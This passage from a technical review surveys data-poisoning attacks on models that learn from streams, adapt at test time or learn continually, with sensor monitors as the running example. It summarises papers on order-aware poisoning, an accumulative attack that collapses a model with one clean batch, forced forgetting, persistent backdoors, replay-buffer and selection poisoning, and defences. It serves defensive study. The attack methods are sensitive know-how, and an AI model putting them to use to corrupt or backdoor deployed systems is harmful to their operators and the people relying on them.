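The white-box attacker knows the training method, any defences and the entire stream in advance, including its order. The experiments used simple linear classifiers on streams of 400 examples, drawn from two image collections, a spam dataset and artificial data. The learner forced every example into a fixed range, so the attacker could not benefit from extreme values.

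The best attacks that took the order of the data into account did more damage than flipping labels or using an older method that ignored order. With a constant learning rate, the semi-online attacks concentrated on the end of the stream, because later data weakens the effect of earlier data. In the running estimate, each new reading removes a tenth of the influence of all earlier ones, so after 22 readings an old one has about a tenth of its original effect. In the fully-online setting, the attacks mostly favoured the beginning, where a change can do harm for longer.

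Wang and Chaudhuri also tested learning rates that shrink over time. The attacks worked best when the rate shrank quickly, and in that case they targeted the beginning of the stream in both settings. Kloft and Laskov's never-forgetting detector also has a quickly shrinking learning rate, yet it was the hardest to move. The results differ because Kloft and Laskov's attacker arrives after the detector has learned from clean data, whereas Wang and Chaudhuri's can falsify the first examples, which then dominate the model. A shrinking learning rate makes early learning harder to change, whether the early data were clean or falsified, so the first readings after installation are the most important for an operator to guard.

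As a remedy, Wang and Chaudhuri suggest, but did not test, averaging the models from the second half of the stream so far to keep any single model from depending heavily on a few examples.

### Planning without knowing the future

No real attacker knows every future reading. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) drops the assumption that they do. It treats poisoning as a problem in optimal control, the mathematics of how best to steer a system towards a goal, with the model as the system. At each step, the attacker knows the model's current parameters and the reading that has just arrived, and decides how to alter that reading before the model learns from it.

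At each step, the attacker incurs two penalties, one that grows with the distance between the model and their goal and one that grows with the size of the alteration. They try to minimise the total over time, with later penalties counting slightly less. To do this, they guess the coming readings from past ones, plan a sequence of alterations, carry out only the first and then plan again. Engineers call this method model predictive control and use it to run petrochemical plants, among other things.

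In one experiment, the model tracked the centres of two clusters of data. Its estimates started at −2 and +2 and, without an attack, would have moved to the true values of −1 and +1. The attacker wanted them at −3 and +3. Over 500 steps, the total cost to the attacker was:

| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | 3,643 |
| Minimises only the cost of the current step | 3,372 |
| Plans ahead, future unknown | 1,265 |
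| Uses a strategy learned beforehand by trial and error | 1,267 |
| Knows the whole future stream | 1,256 |

Not knowing the future made almost no difference to the planning attacker. It made large changes early, which moved the model quickly towards the goal, and then needed only small ones to hold it there. The short-sighted attacker never made the large early changes and achieved very little. On ten tasks with real data, the planning attacker did as well as one with full knowledge of the future in all seven cases where it could look 80 steps ahead. It did worse when it could look only 20 steps ahead.

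Zhang and colleagues penalize large alterations, but no filter rejects them. An attacker who had to get past a filter could not start with such large steps. The planning was also slow, with a limit of 24 hours for 300 readings, or nearly five minutes each. That might be fast enough for a tank level that changes over hours, but not for a vibration node that reports every second. The strategy learned by trial and error took a day to train, but the attacker could then use it without planning again.

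Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, studied the same control problem for an attacker who changes labels but not readings. In their teacher-student setup, a teacher model supplies the correct labels, the attacker changes them, and a student model learns from the result one batch at a time. Because all the models have the same form, the researchers could calculate exactly where a simple linear student ends up.

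They found that a short-sighted attack can be nearly as good as one that knows the future. Their attacker is less short-sighted than the one in the earlier result, because it looks one update ahead and multiplies the damage at that point by a carefully chosen weight. In the linear experiments, that weight is about 50, roughly the number of updates for which the model retains the damage. An attacker who knows how quickly the model forgets apparently doesn't need elaborate planning.

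Their formula for the linear case also bears directly on learning one step at a time. Let d be the distance the student finally moves, where 0 means that it has learned the truth and 1 that it has learned what the attacker wanted. On average,

d = 1 / (1 + C · P/(P + 2))

Here P is the number of examples in each batch, and C is how much the attacker minds making large changes. With C = 1, a student that learns from single examples moves 75% of the way to the attacker's goal, compared with 55% for batches of ten and 50% for very large batches. The attacker in this formula has to shift all the labels in a batch by the same proportion, so they can tailor the change to each example only when the batch size is one. If they can tailor every label separately, the student moves 75% of the way whatever the batch size, so collecting readings into batches would give no protection against such an attacker.

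An attacker who can change only part of each batch does much worse. With large batches, controlling a tenth of the labels has the same effect as multiplying the penalty on every change by ten. For C = 1, an attacker with that much control moves the student only about 9% of the way to the target.

Accuracy was a poor guide to how far the student had moved. When the attacker wanted every answer reversed, a linear student with very large batches answered correctly until it was halfway to the attacker's goal, then got everything wrong. Accuracy collapsed in a similar way for image classifiers, though less abruptly with small batches. The analysis includes no defences and assumes that successive examples are independent, which sensor readings usually aren't.

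### One update that breaks the model

In 2021, Pang and colleagues designed an accumulative attack that exploits this gap between accuracy and parameters. Ordinary poisoning lowers accuracy a little with each update, so a monitor has time to stop the training. In the accumulative attack, the attacker first uses many updates to make the model fragile while hardly changing its accuracy, then ruins the model with a single further update.

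Normally, training on one batch of good data also improves the model on other data. To a close approximation, the effect of one update is

L(V; θₜ₊₁) ≈ L(V; θₜ) − β ∇L(V; θₜ) · ∇L(B; θₜ)

- V is a set of held-out examples that stands for the model's normal work.
- B is the batch used for the update.
- The dot between the two gradients stands for their dot product, which is positive when they point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite ones.

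The loss on V usually falls because the two gradients roughly agree. The attacker looks for parameters that make them disagree as strongly as possible for one batch B, called the trigger batch. Learning from B then makes the model worse at everything else.

To get there, the attacker replaces each genuine batch Sₜ with an altered version Aₜ, chosen to make the following as large as possible:

∇L(Aₜ; θₜ) · [∇L(Sₜ; θₜ) + λHₜ]

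The first term in the brackets is the gradient on the genuine batch. As long as the altered batch has a similar gradient, the model keeps learning more or less normally and stays accurate. The second term causes the harm through Hₜ, the direction in parameter space that would most increase the agreement between V and the trigger batch. Since an update subtracts the gradient, an altered batch whose gradient points along Hₜ reduces that agreement. λ sets the balance between hiding the attack and doing harm.

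Pang and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained an image classifier on clean data for 40 passes, reaching 83.38% accuracy. They then ran the hidden phase for two more passes, or 1,000 updates, and accuracy fell only to 82.09%. One update on the trigger batch then cut it to 27.66%. When they instead gave the clean model an ordinary poisoned batch, its accuracy fell to 72.07%.

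The trigger batch in the main test was completely clean, so an operator who inspected the last batch before the collapse would have found nothing wrong. Going back one version wouldn't help much, because that version is already fragile and would break again on the same batch. Unlike a backdoor's trigger, the trigger batch is training data, and learning from it makes the whole model fail.

Pang and colleagues put the share of poisoned data at 4.76%, because the attacker altered all of the data during the hidden phase, which made up 2 of 42 passes. This low figure reflects how long the model had trained beforehand more than how little control the attacker needed. If the same two poisoned passes had followed 98 clean ones, the share would have been 2%.

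### What the attacker had to control

The most striking figures come from a simulation of federated learning in which the attacker altered the updates that devices send to the server, rather than the photographs. Each update to the model combined contributions from 100 simulated devices, and the server limited the size of the total, a precaution called gradient clipping. The table compares this simulation with the experiments in which the attacker could change only the photographs.

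| What the attacker alters | Attack | Accuracy before the final update | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device updates | Poisoned batch only | 83.38% | 72.07% |
| Device updates | Hidden phase, then a clean trigger batch | 82.09% | 27.66% |
| Photographs | Poisoned batch only | 83.38% | 80.52% |
| Photographs | Hidden phase, then a poisoned trigger batch | 81.16% | 70.13% |

Each pixel in the photographs could change by up to a tenth of its range. The hidden phase still made the final update several times as harmful, but a drop of 11 points is far from a collapse. (Slightly larger drops in the same experiments depended on raising the learner's momentum setting during the attack, which someone who controls only the data couldn't do.) An attacker who falsifies sensor readings is closer to this second case.

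The accumulative attack's advantage is that it does its damage with smaller updates, which fit under the limit set by clipping. Without clipping, a crude poisoned update was enough to cut accuracy to 10.18%, about what guessing would achieve with ten classes, so the attacker didn't need a hidden phase. When Pang and colleagues made the clipping limit ten times stricter, accuracy after the trigger was 69.54%, and with a limit a hundred times stricter it was 80.98%. Strict limits also slowed ordinary learning.

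In the federated version, an attacker who controls just one device out of 100 can turn the sum of the updates into the one they want if the server clips only that sum. The attacker works out what the other devices are contributing and sends an update that makes up the difference. The attacker needs more devices if the server clips each update before adding them up.

All of this assumes a white-box attacker who can read the model's parameters at every step, can calculate the alterations before the model learns from each batch, and knows the trigger batch in advance. In the federated simulation, the attacker also knows the random seeds. Pang and colleagues point out that in federated learning the server sends the model to the devices, which gives them access to its parameters. Somebody who tampers with a sensor that sends data to a model in the cloud would normally have no such access.

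### Models that adapt during use, without labels

Recent work on labelled streams has often used simpler attacks. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested five streaming learners for Internet of Things networks against flipped labels and added noise. After adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, the best learners had F1 scores of 0.904 against flipped labels and 0.933 against noise at the highest poisoning rate. These results are encouraging, but neither attack requires the attacker to track the model's state, so the results may not show how well the learners would withstand an attacker who does.

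Much of the newer research on adaptive attackers concerns test-time adaptation, in which a trained model adjusts itself to the inputs it receives while in use. A camera model trained in clear weather might adapt to fog this way. Some methods recalculate the average and spread of the model's internal signals from the current batch of inputs. Others change the parameters so that the model's predictions become more confident. Neither kind of method needs labels, which is convenient for devices in the field, but without labels the operator can't measure accuracy and may not notice when it falls.

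*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) describes an early attack in which the attacker adds malicious inputs to the batch from which the model adapts, causing it to misclassify other people's inputs. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) objected that this attacker knew too much, including the model's parameters at every moment and the other users' inputs. In another early attack, the attacker submitted all the poisoned inputs before adaptation began. Su and colleagues' more realistic attacker knows only the model as it was first released, submits inputs like any other user and shares the stream with everyone else.

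Feedback also hinders the attacker, because every input sent to probe the model changes it, so the attacker can't test two versions of a false input on the same model. Su and colleagues got around this by training a copy to imitate the model's answers to the attacker's own inputs. Attacks designed on the copy worked about as well as those designed with the real parameters, which suggests that white-box access matters less than it seems, at least when the original model is public.

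Under these rules, Su and colleagues found the adaptation methods "more robust than previously believed", although their own attack still did more damage than earlier ones. They drew ideas for defence from the sturdier methods, such as learning only from confident predictions, averaging the parameters over time and occasionally resetting some of them at random. They also exploited an obvious weakness in the first of these defences by designing inputs that make the model confidently wrong.

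*FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends the threat to federated systems, where each device adapts the shared model to its own surroundings during use.

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack that is harder to notice than earlier targeted attacks. Those pushed every input of a certain kind towards the same wrong answer, so that answer suddenly became very common. In the new attack, only inputs that carry a chosen trigger, such as a patch stuck on an object, get the wrong answer. In tests on standard sets of distorted photographs, the attack worked on about 90% of inputs with the trigger, while the overall mix of predictions stayed close to normal. The result is much like a backdoor, but the attacker never touches the original training data. The attacker knows the released model, but not how it adapts or what other users send.

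In 99.9% of the steps used to design the false inputs, misleading the model conflicted with leaving its other answers unchanged. Nguyen and Nguyen therefore prioritized misleading the model over stealth.

Their attack works when the attacker's inputs and the triggered ones are in the same batch, so it suits a fleet of cameras that share one model in the cloud better than a device that adapts only to its own sensor. The shared batch also makes it hard to tell how much of the effect is lasting poisoning. Su and colleagues had raised this point about the first attack, whose false inputs could distort the batch's averages, and therefore the model's current answers, without much changing the parameters it carries forward.

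## How does poisoning exploit a model that must remember old tasks?

A model that forgets quickly also loses the effects of poisoned data quickly. Continual learning removes some of that protection because it aims to preserve what the model has learned. For example, a vibration monitor that learned to recognise worn bearings last year should still recognise them after a year of data that contains none. This requires extra mechanisms in the training procedure, and an attacker can try to break them or make them preserve something harmful.

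A model that must remember old tasks has to balance stability, the ability to keep old knowledge, against plasticity, the ability to learn new things. It has to learn to recognise the next fault without overwriting what it already knows.

### Three ways of keeping old knowledge

One approach penalises changes to the parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a classic method of this kind, learns a new task by minimising

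L_new(θ) + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

- L_new is the loss on the new task.
- θᵢ* is the value that parameter i had after the earlier tasks.
- Fᵢ is an estimate of how important parameter i is to those tasks.
- λ sets the balance. A larger value gives more stability and less plasticity.

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which earlier tasks set to 2, and the new task has the loss (θ − 4)², which pulls it towards 4. With a penalty of λF(θ − 2)² for moving away from 2, the parameter settles at 3 if λF is 1 and at 2.2 if λF is 9. The penalty reduces the movement whether or not the new data are poisoned, but an attacker whose data pull towards 14 can still move the parameter to 3.2 when λF is 9. A related method, learning without forgetting (LwF), penalises departures from the old model's answers rather than from its parameters.

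Another approach stores old examples in a buffer and replays them during training. A third gives each task its own parameters. Dynamically expandable representation (DER), for instance, freezes the parts of the network that served earlier tasks and adds a new part for each new task, so the model keeps growing, which is awkward on a small device.

*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on network traffic records. The model learned normal traffic and seven kinds of attack in four stages. Without any protection against forgetting, its final accuracy was 0.0052, almost exactly the share of test records that belonged to the last stage. EWC raised accuracy only to 0.0324 and LwF to 0.0699. Replay reached 0.9949 with a buffer that held 1% of each class's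 training records. An operator who saw these figures would probably choose replay and would then need to protect the buffer.

Most tests of attacks on continual learning use small image datasets, such as MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, rather than sensor streams, though research on network traffic is an exception. Researchers divide the image classes into groups and present each group as a separate task. A pump's vibration rarely changes in such distinct steps, so the results show which mechanisms can fail, but the percentages may not carry over to sensors.

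### Forcing the model to forget

*BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that adds noise to the data of a new task so that learning it destroys the model's knowledge of earlier ones. The attacker has the model's parameters and all the data for the new task, but doesn't have the data from earlier tasks or know which method the operator uses to prevent forgetting.

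The attacker first creates rough substitutes for the missing data. A program starts with arbitrary images and adjusts their pixels until the model confidently assigns each image to an old class. The adjustments also make the images look more natural and produce internal signals closer to those recorded in the model during training. On CIFAR-100, these substitutes worked about as well for the attacker as the real old images.

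The attacker then looks for the noise δ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

L_old(θ(δ)) − η L_new(θ(δ)), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

- θ(δ) stands for the model's parameters after it has trained on the noisy data.
- L_old is the loss on the reconstructed old images.
- L_new is the loss on clean images from the new task.
- ε limits the noise, as a fraction of each pixel's full range.
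- η says how much the attacker wants the new task to look healthy. A "reckless" attacker sets it to zero, and a "cautious" one does not.

An exact solution would require tracing the noise's effect through the entire training run. Abbasi and colleagues instead look only one training step ahead and assume ordinary training with no protection against forgetting. The noise still worked against all five penalty-based methods they tried. The table gives their results for EWC. Forgetting is the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks, in percentage points, and the figure in brackets is the accuracy on the new task.

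| Dataset | Noise limit ε | Reckless attack | Cautious attack | Random noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 12.6 (51.0%) | 9.5 (58.8%) | 5.1 (67.0%) | 5.2 (68.3%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 29.1 (25.5%) | 24.7 (42.2%) | 12.2 (57.5%) | 5.2 (68.3%) |
| miniImageNet | 0.1 | 23.1 (28.3%) | 15.0 (42.5%) | 1.5 (64.2%) | 3.9 (56.8%) |
| miniImageNet | 0.3 | 34.4 (22.5%) | 27.9 (32.2%) | 14.6 (58.0%) | 3.9 (56.8%) |
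| Tiny ImageNet | 0.1 | 7.1 (35.6%) | 5.8 (39.2%) | −0.7 (52.6%) | 0.4 (53.0%) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.3 | 25.9 (16.2%) | 28.4 (11.6%) | 7.3 (44.6%) | 0.4 (53.0%) |

Even at the lower noise limit, the cautious attack still lowered accuracy on the new task by 9 to 15 points, a drop that an operator with a clean test set might well notice. In these tests, the attacker altered every image in the last task, which made up 5% to 10% of all the training data. Altering a smaller share caused less forgetting.

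Abbasi and colleagues also tested the obvious defence, a stronger penalty. It weakened the attack slightly but made the model much worse at its normal work.

### An attacker who sees only the current task

In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that the attacker has a copy of the model, which few attackers would have. Their attacker knows nothing about the model or the other tasks. The attacker supplies the data for one task and poisons the images with ordinary damage, such as blur, without changing the labels.

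Blurring every image in a task changes how the model represents its classes. Blurring only half of the classes lets the model separate the two halves by sharpness instead of learning what the objects look like. In one CIFAR-10 test, the model almost never recognised clean images of the blurred class afterwards, and it assigned far too many images to the sharp class from the same task.

The next table gives the final accuracy, in per cent, of models that used LwF.

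| Dataset | Poison | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 62.3 | 50.2 | 63.9 | 60.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | All classes blurred | 59.1 | 39.9 | 65.4 | 57.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Half the classes blurred | 43.8 | 41.9 | 50.2 | 46.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | None | 23.0 | 47.3 | 65.9 | 41.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | All classes blurred | 12.5 | 23.3 | 58.6 | 29.7 |
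| Tiny ImageNet | Half the classes blurred | 17.5 | 33.9 | 62.0 | 35.1 |

On CIFAR-100, either form of blur cut overall accuracy from 48.8% to about 39% or 40%. In a model trained on all the classes together, the same blur harmed only the blurred classes. The damage to other tasks therefore came from learning in sequence, where the model had no clean examples of the other classes to correct it.

The word "devastating" in the title fits LwF better than EWC. On CIFAR-100, EWC reached only 33.9% accuracy without an attack, and blur lowered that by one or two points.

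The attacker also needs nearly complete control of the task. Blurring every image in half of the CIFAR-100 task's classes alters 5% of the whole dataset. When the researchers blurred only 80% of those images, or 4% of the dataset, the attack became much weaker. For a fleet of devices, this suggests that an attacker who supplies all the data from one site, while the model is learning only from that site, is more dangerous than one who spreads the same number of readings across a year.

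When Pawlak and colleagues raised λ from 1 to 10 in LwF, the accuracy lost to poisoning fell from 12.6 to 7.4 points on later tasks but grew from 3.1 to 7.1 points on earlier ones.

They also tested a detector. It measures how much the model's internal signals change during a task, layer by layer, and compares the result with a task known to be clean. If the change builds up too fast, the operator discards the update and returns to the previous version of the model. With the simplest threshold, the detector caught 80% of the tasks with blur in every class and 60% of those with blur in half the classes, and it wrongly flagged about 2% of clean tasks. Even that false-alarm rate could be a problem where attacks are rare. If one task in a hundred were poisoned by half-class blur, nearly four out of five alarms would be false. (The paper puts the share of poisoned tasks in the test at 8%, but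 its accuracy figures match 20 poisoned tasks out of 65.)

A buffer of 2,000 clean examples protected the other tasks much better. With simple replay on CIFAR-10, blurring all the images in one task cut accuracy on that task from 74.8% to zero but did not harm earlier or later tasks. Pawlak and colleagues call a guaranteed clean buffer unrealistic, since a real attacker could poison more than one task and some of the poisoned data would end up in the buffer.

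### Backdoors that survive later training

Forgetting can also help the operator by erasing a backdoor. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) planted three existing kinds of backdoor in the first of five CIFAR-10 tasks. In one example, a small patch in the corner of a photograph made the model classify a dog as a cat. As the model learned more tasks, its answers came to depend on the dog's face again, and the backdoors stopped working between the second and fourth tasks.

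Guo and colleagues looked for parts of the network that later training hardly changes, so that a backdoor placed there would last. They found that weights important to the first task had moved by an average of 0.05 after four more tasks, compared with 0.36 for weights chosen at random. An attacker can identify the important weights with the same kind of importance score that EWC uses to select which weights to protect. A backdoor in those weights survived, while one in random weights began to fail as soon as the model learned the second task.

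The researchers built two attacks on this idea:

- The *latent* backdoor requires control of the training for one task. The attacker writes the backdoor into the important weights, and all later training is honest. An operator could import such a backdoor by building on a model downloaded from the internet.
- The *blind* backdoor hides in the training code, where it alters the calculation of the loss and adds triggers to some of the examples. The attacker never sees the data, but their code runs during every task.

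The main tests covered MNIST and CIFAR-10, two kinds of neural network and six methods of preventing forgetting. About 5% of the examples in the poisoned task carried the trigger. Averaged over the tasks, the latent backdoor worked on 82% to 95% of triggered images, and it usually lowered accuracy on normal images by a few percentage points. Under Learning without Forgetting (LwF), the older backdoors had average success rates of 73% to 75% and faded with each task, while the two new ones averaged 90% and 92% and stayed fairly steady. An orange ball placed in the scene also worked as a trigger 82% to 86% of the time, although 10% of the first task's images had to contain it.

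Two existing defences barely reduced the attack's 90% success rate. SentiNet, which looks for small image regions that dominate the model's decision, lowered it to 89.5%. I-BAU, which searches for possible triggers and retrains the model to ignore them, lowered it to 88%. But the attacker had added a term to the training loss to get past each defence, so these figures apply to an attacker who knows the defence in advance and controls the training.

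An attacker who can only falsify sensor readings can do neither. The three older backdoors are a better guide to what such an attacker could achieve, and they faded after a few tasks. Replay could keep a backdoor from fading if the false readings got into the buffer.

### Poison in the replay buffer

A stored example influences every later round of training, unlike a reading that the model uses once. Ariffin and colleagues gave an attacker write access to the buffer of their network-traffic model, but no access to the model itself.

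In one attack, the attacker gave a wrong label to every record stored in the buffer, which held 1% of the training records. Accuracy fell from above 0.99 to 0.0053, about the same as with no protection against forgetting. Ariffin and colleagues describe this as a collapse at a 1% budget, which could mislead readers because the 1% is the buffer's size, not the share of its labels that the attacker changed. An operator should be able to catch such a crude attack by checking whether the previous model still agrees with the stored labels.

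The other attack planted a backdoor by altering the timing between data packets in some of the stored records and labelling those records as normal traffic. After further training, the model classified 95% to 100% of attack traffic with this timing as normal. A real attacker could produce the trigger simply by sending packets at a certain pace. Vibration data also has natural timing patterns, so this trigger is closer to what might appear in a sensor stream than a patch on a photograph would be.

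Overall accuracy stayed above 0.97, but this is weak evidence that the poisoning was well hidden, because normal traffic and one very common attack made up almost 97% of the records. A model could miss nearly every instance of the six rarer attacks and still score about 0.97. An operator tracking accuracy for each class separately would have a better chance of noticing damage, but only a test that contained the trigger would reveal the backdoor itself.

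### Choosing what the model rehearses

*Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) describes an attack by an insider who controls only the software that picks which stored examples to replay. The insider can influence those picks without altering any data, for instance by changing priority settings or the seed of a random-number generator. They can read the stored labels and a log of how badly the model did on each example, but can't see or change the model's parameters.

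The operator is assumed to audit the picks. The number of replayed examples must stay fixed, and the mix of classes must stay close to the mix in the buffer. Within those limits, the attacker chooses the shares p of the different classes to make this sum as large as possible:

Σ_c u_c p_c, subject to D(p, p₀) ≤ δ

- u_c is a score for class c, which the attacker derives from the logged losses to estimate how much harm it would do to replay more of that class.
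- p₀ is the normal mix of classes.
- D measures how far the new mix departs from the normal one.
- δ is the largest departure that the audit allows.

Suppose each of ten classes makes up 10% of the buffer, and D is the share of the batch that has moved from one class to another. With δ = 0.1, the attacker can stop replaying one class and replay another twice as often. The model then forgets the missing class, although every example it trains on is genuine. In a second version, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The best attack then spreads the change more smoothly over all classes.

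Sharshar and colleagues tested both versions against four replay methods, using a buffer of 500 images and replaying 50 at a time. The smoother version roughly halved accuracy. With ER-ACE, one of the sturdier methods, accuracy fell from 65.2% to 34.2% on CIFAR-10, from 44.2% to 23.3% on CIFAR-100, from 23.5% to 13.1% on Tiny ImageNet, and from 68.7% to 36.0% on CORe50, a dataset of 50 kinds of object. The cruder version often did slightly more damage but also differed more from the normal mix.

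The audit figures make it hard to tell why the attack worked so well. In most settings, at least 95% of the batches used no more than about 5% of the deviation from the normal class mix that the audit allowed. Under the cruder version's measure, moving one of 50 images to another class would use 20% of that allowance, so the class mix must have stayed almost normal most of the time. This doesn't fit well with the explanation that missing classes cause the forgetting. The attacker also picks which images to replay within each class, which an audit of class shares can't detect. This may account for some of the damage, though accuracy rose slightly when the researchers used the loss scores to pick examples without the rest of the attack.

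The tests included no defence beyond these audits. Sharshar and colleagues suggest cryptographic logs of the selected examples and proof that the selection software is unmodified, but leave both to future work. An operator could also prevent the insider from choosing the examples by drawing them with a random seed that nobody can predict or alter.

### Why small devices may keep poison longer

Alfous and Kuniyilh argue that poison is likely to last longer in connected devices than in a data centre. They base this on earlier research and the limits of the hardware, and their paper reports no experiments.

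Small buffers make poisoning more effective and harder to detect. Ten poisoned examples make up 2% of a buffer that holds 500, but 20% of one that holds 50, and the model trains on them again at every update. A small buffer also contains too few examples for statistical methods to reliably separate a poisoned group from a clean one, and many of those methods need more memory and computing power than an edge device has. Devices rarely retrain their models from scratch, so a compromised model can stay in use for a long time.

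Alfous and Kuniyilh focus mainly on contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar readings similar internal representations and different readings distinct ones. It suits devices because it can learn from unlabelled data. If an attacker gets a vibration trigger into the group of readings that represents healthy operation, each replay pulls the trigger closer to that group. The backdoor would then be part of how the model represents its data, so replacing only the final classification layer might not remove it.

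This seems plausible, and the network-traffic results support the part about replay. But nobody has yet shown how much longer a backdoor lasts with contrastive learning than without it, and the paper's vulnerability ratings for different kinds of learning, such as "high" and "very high", are judgements rather than measurements. Its proposed remedies also have drawbacks. For example, letting the model forget a little more could weaken a backdoor but would also bring back some of the forgetting the buffer is meant to prevent.

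### Blocking what the model has yet to learn

An attacker who knows what the model will learn next can try to use poisoned data to stop it from learning that. Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, call such poison a learning blocker. They tested six versions in 4,480 simulations, about half of them without an attack, for comparison. The CIFAR-10 tests covered DER and two replay methods, ER-ACE and iCaRL, while the MNIST tests used only iCaRL. Each task contained a single class.

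Two of the attacks are simple swaps that require no knowledge of the model:

- In a *label exchange*, the attacker gives all the examples in one task the label of a class that the model will learn later. On MNIST, a "2" might carry the label "9". When the real nines arrive, the model has already learned something else under that name. Accuracy on the later class fell by up to 62 points on MNIST and by up to 40 points for DER on CIFAR-10.
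- In a *full tensor exchange*, the attacker keeps the labels but replaces the images with images of the later class. This lowered accuracy on the later class by up to 60 points on MNIST, where it worked best if the attacker poisoned the very first task. On CIFAR-10, DER learned the later class about as well as before, but all three methods forgot more, by up to about 25 points.

In a factory, the first swap might involve somebody learning that engineers will soon add a "cracked shaft" category and labeling a batch of ordinary wear as cracked shafts. This would be hard to hide, because the category would appear in the data before anyone had introduced it. Even the software library that Kluss and Bunzel used for their simulations had automatic checks that interfered with the swap, and they needed several attempts to get around them.

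The other four attacks make small, calculated changes to fewer than half of a task's 5,000 images on average. The attacker needs a copy of the model and must know how it prevents forgetting. Two of these attacks alter the data of the task that the attacker wants to block, and in most cases cut accuracy on that task to nearly zero. This is closer to ordinary poisoning, since the model fails on a class whose training data the attacker has corrupted.

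The remaining two alter an earlier task so that the model will fail to learn a later, clean one. This would be the most worrying kind of learning blocker because the data would look normal when the failure appeared, but it mostly didn't work. When the attacker pulled the earlier images towards the later class, DER learned that class as well as before, and iCaRL learned it better in five of eight cases. Pushing the images away from the later class lowered accuracy by at most about 10 points in most cases and sometimes raised it. Both versions also greatly reduced accuracy on the altered task, which an operator could notice before the later task began.

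Kluss and Bunzel tested no defences. They leave open whether a smaller share of swapped examples would be enough, and whether the results depend on the order in which the model learns its classes.

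## Can an attack be told apart from a real change in the world?

An operator often can't tell an attack from a real change from the readings alone. Suppose a technician replaces a worn bearing in a pump, and the pump's normal vibration drops from 0.50 to 0.40. If the model learns only from readings within 0.05 of its current estimate, it will reject the new normal readings and keep treating 0.50 as normal. A new fault that raises the vibration back to 0.50 will then look healthy. If the operator widens the limit to 0.15, the model can follow the repair, but it can also follow an attacker who shifts the readings by the same amount and then shifts them again.

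Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) explain in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* that a learner that treats every new pattern as corrupted can't adapt to real changes. *METANOIA* (2025), a paper on an intrusion detector that keeps learning, points out that filtering out the malicious data first would be circular, because a system that could already recognise that data would not need the detector it was training. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* adds that earlier research dealt with either drift or attacks, but an operator who retrains a model has to deal with both.

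Refusing to adapt to real changes also makes a model less accurate. In 400 experiments on malware classifiers, *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) found that classifiers retrained whenever a detector reported drift were much more accurate than those never retrained, and only slightly less accurate than those retrained on a schedule.

### A game between attacker and defender

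Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out when a defender can guarantee that a model still learns the truth. They studied methods that penalise changes to the parameters, such as EWC. For each new task t, these methods choose the parameters w that minimise

Lₜ(w) + ½ (w − wₜ₋₁)ᵀ Hₜ (w − wₜ₋₁)

- Lₜ is the average loss on the task's data.
- wₜ₋₁ stands for the parameters after the previous task.
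- Hₜ is a matrix that sets how strongly the model resists change. An infinitely large Hₜ freezes the model, which amounts to rejecting the task.

The defender chooses Hₜ to minimise the excess risk, and the attacker chooses how to alter the task's data to maximise it. Excess risk is how much the model's loss, over all tasks so far, exceeds that of the best possible model. The defence succeeds if the excess risk shrinks to zero as the number of tasks, T, grows, which Hu and Duan call convergence.

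They describe an attack by three properties:

- **How many tasks it poisons.** A frequent attack poisons a fixed proportion of all tasks. An infrequent one poisons a limited number, no matter how long training continues.
- **How large the changes are.** The attacker has a budget M for each task, which limits the average total squared change to the data. The attack is unbounded if M grows at least in proportion to T, and bounded if it grows more slowly.
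- **Whether it shifts the average.** A shifted attack pushes the data in some direction on average. A non-shifted attack adds noise that averages out to zero.

| Tasks poisoned | Size of the changes | Shifts the average? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportion | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee of convergence |
| Fixed proportion | Unbounded | Yes or no | No guarantee of convergence |
| Limited number | Unbounded | Yes or no | Convergence, if the defender checks consecutive updates |
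| Fixed proportion | Bounded | No | Convergence, which a better choice of Hₜ makes faster |

### Why two cases have no guarantee

The proof uses a model with one number, like the running estimate of a sensor's normal level. Each task supplies one reading yₜ, which is the true level w* plus some random error. The penalty then makes the new estimate a weighted average of the old estimate and the reading:

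wₜ = cₜ wₜ₋₁ + (1 − cₜ)(yₜ + ηₜ)

Here ηₜ is the attacker's change, and cₜ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the defender sets through the penalty. If the attacker adds the same amount Δ to every reading, the estimate after T tasks is on average

w* + Δ + (c₁ × c₂ × … × c_T)(w₀ − w* − Δ)

If the product of the weights shrinks to zero, the estimate settles at w* + Δ, which is wrong by exactly the attacker's shift. If the product stays above zero, the model keeps some of its initial error, so it might not converge even without an attack.

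Suppose the repaired pump vibrates at 0.40 and the attacker adds 0.10 to every reading. The operator then receives exactly the data that a pump vibrating at 0.50 would produce without an attack. No penalty can distinguish the two cases, and the same seems true of any other method that uses only these readings.

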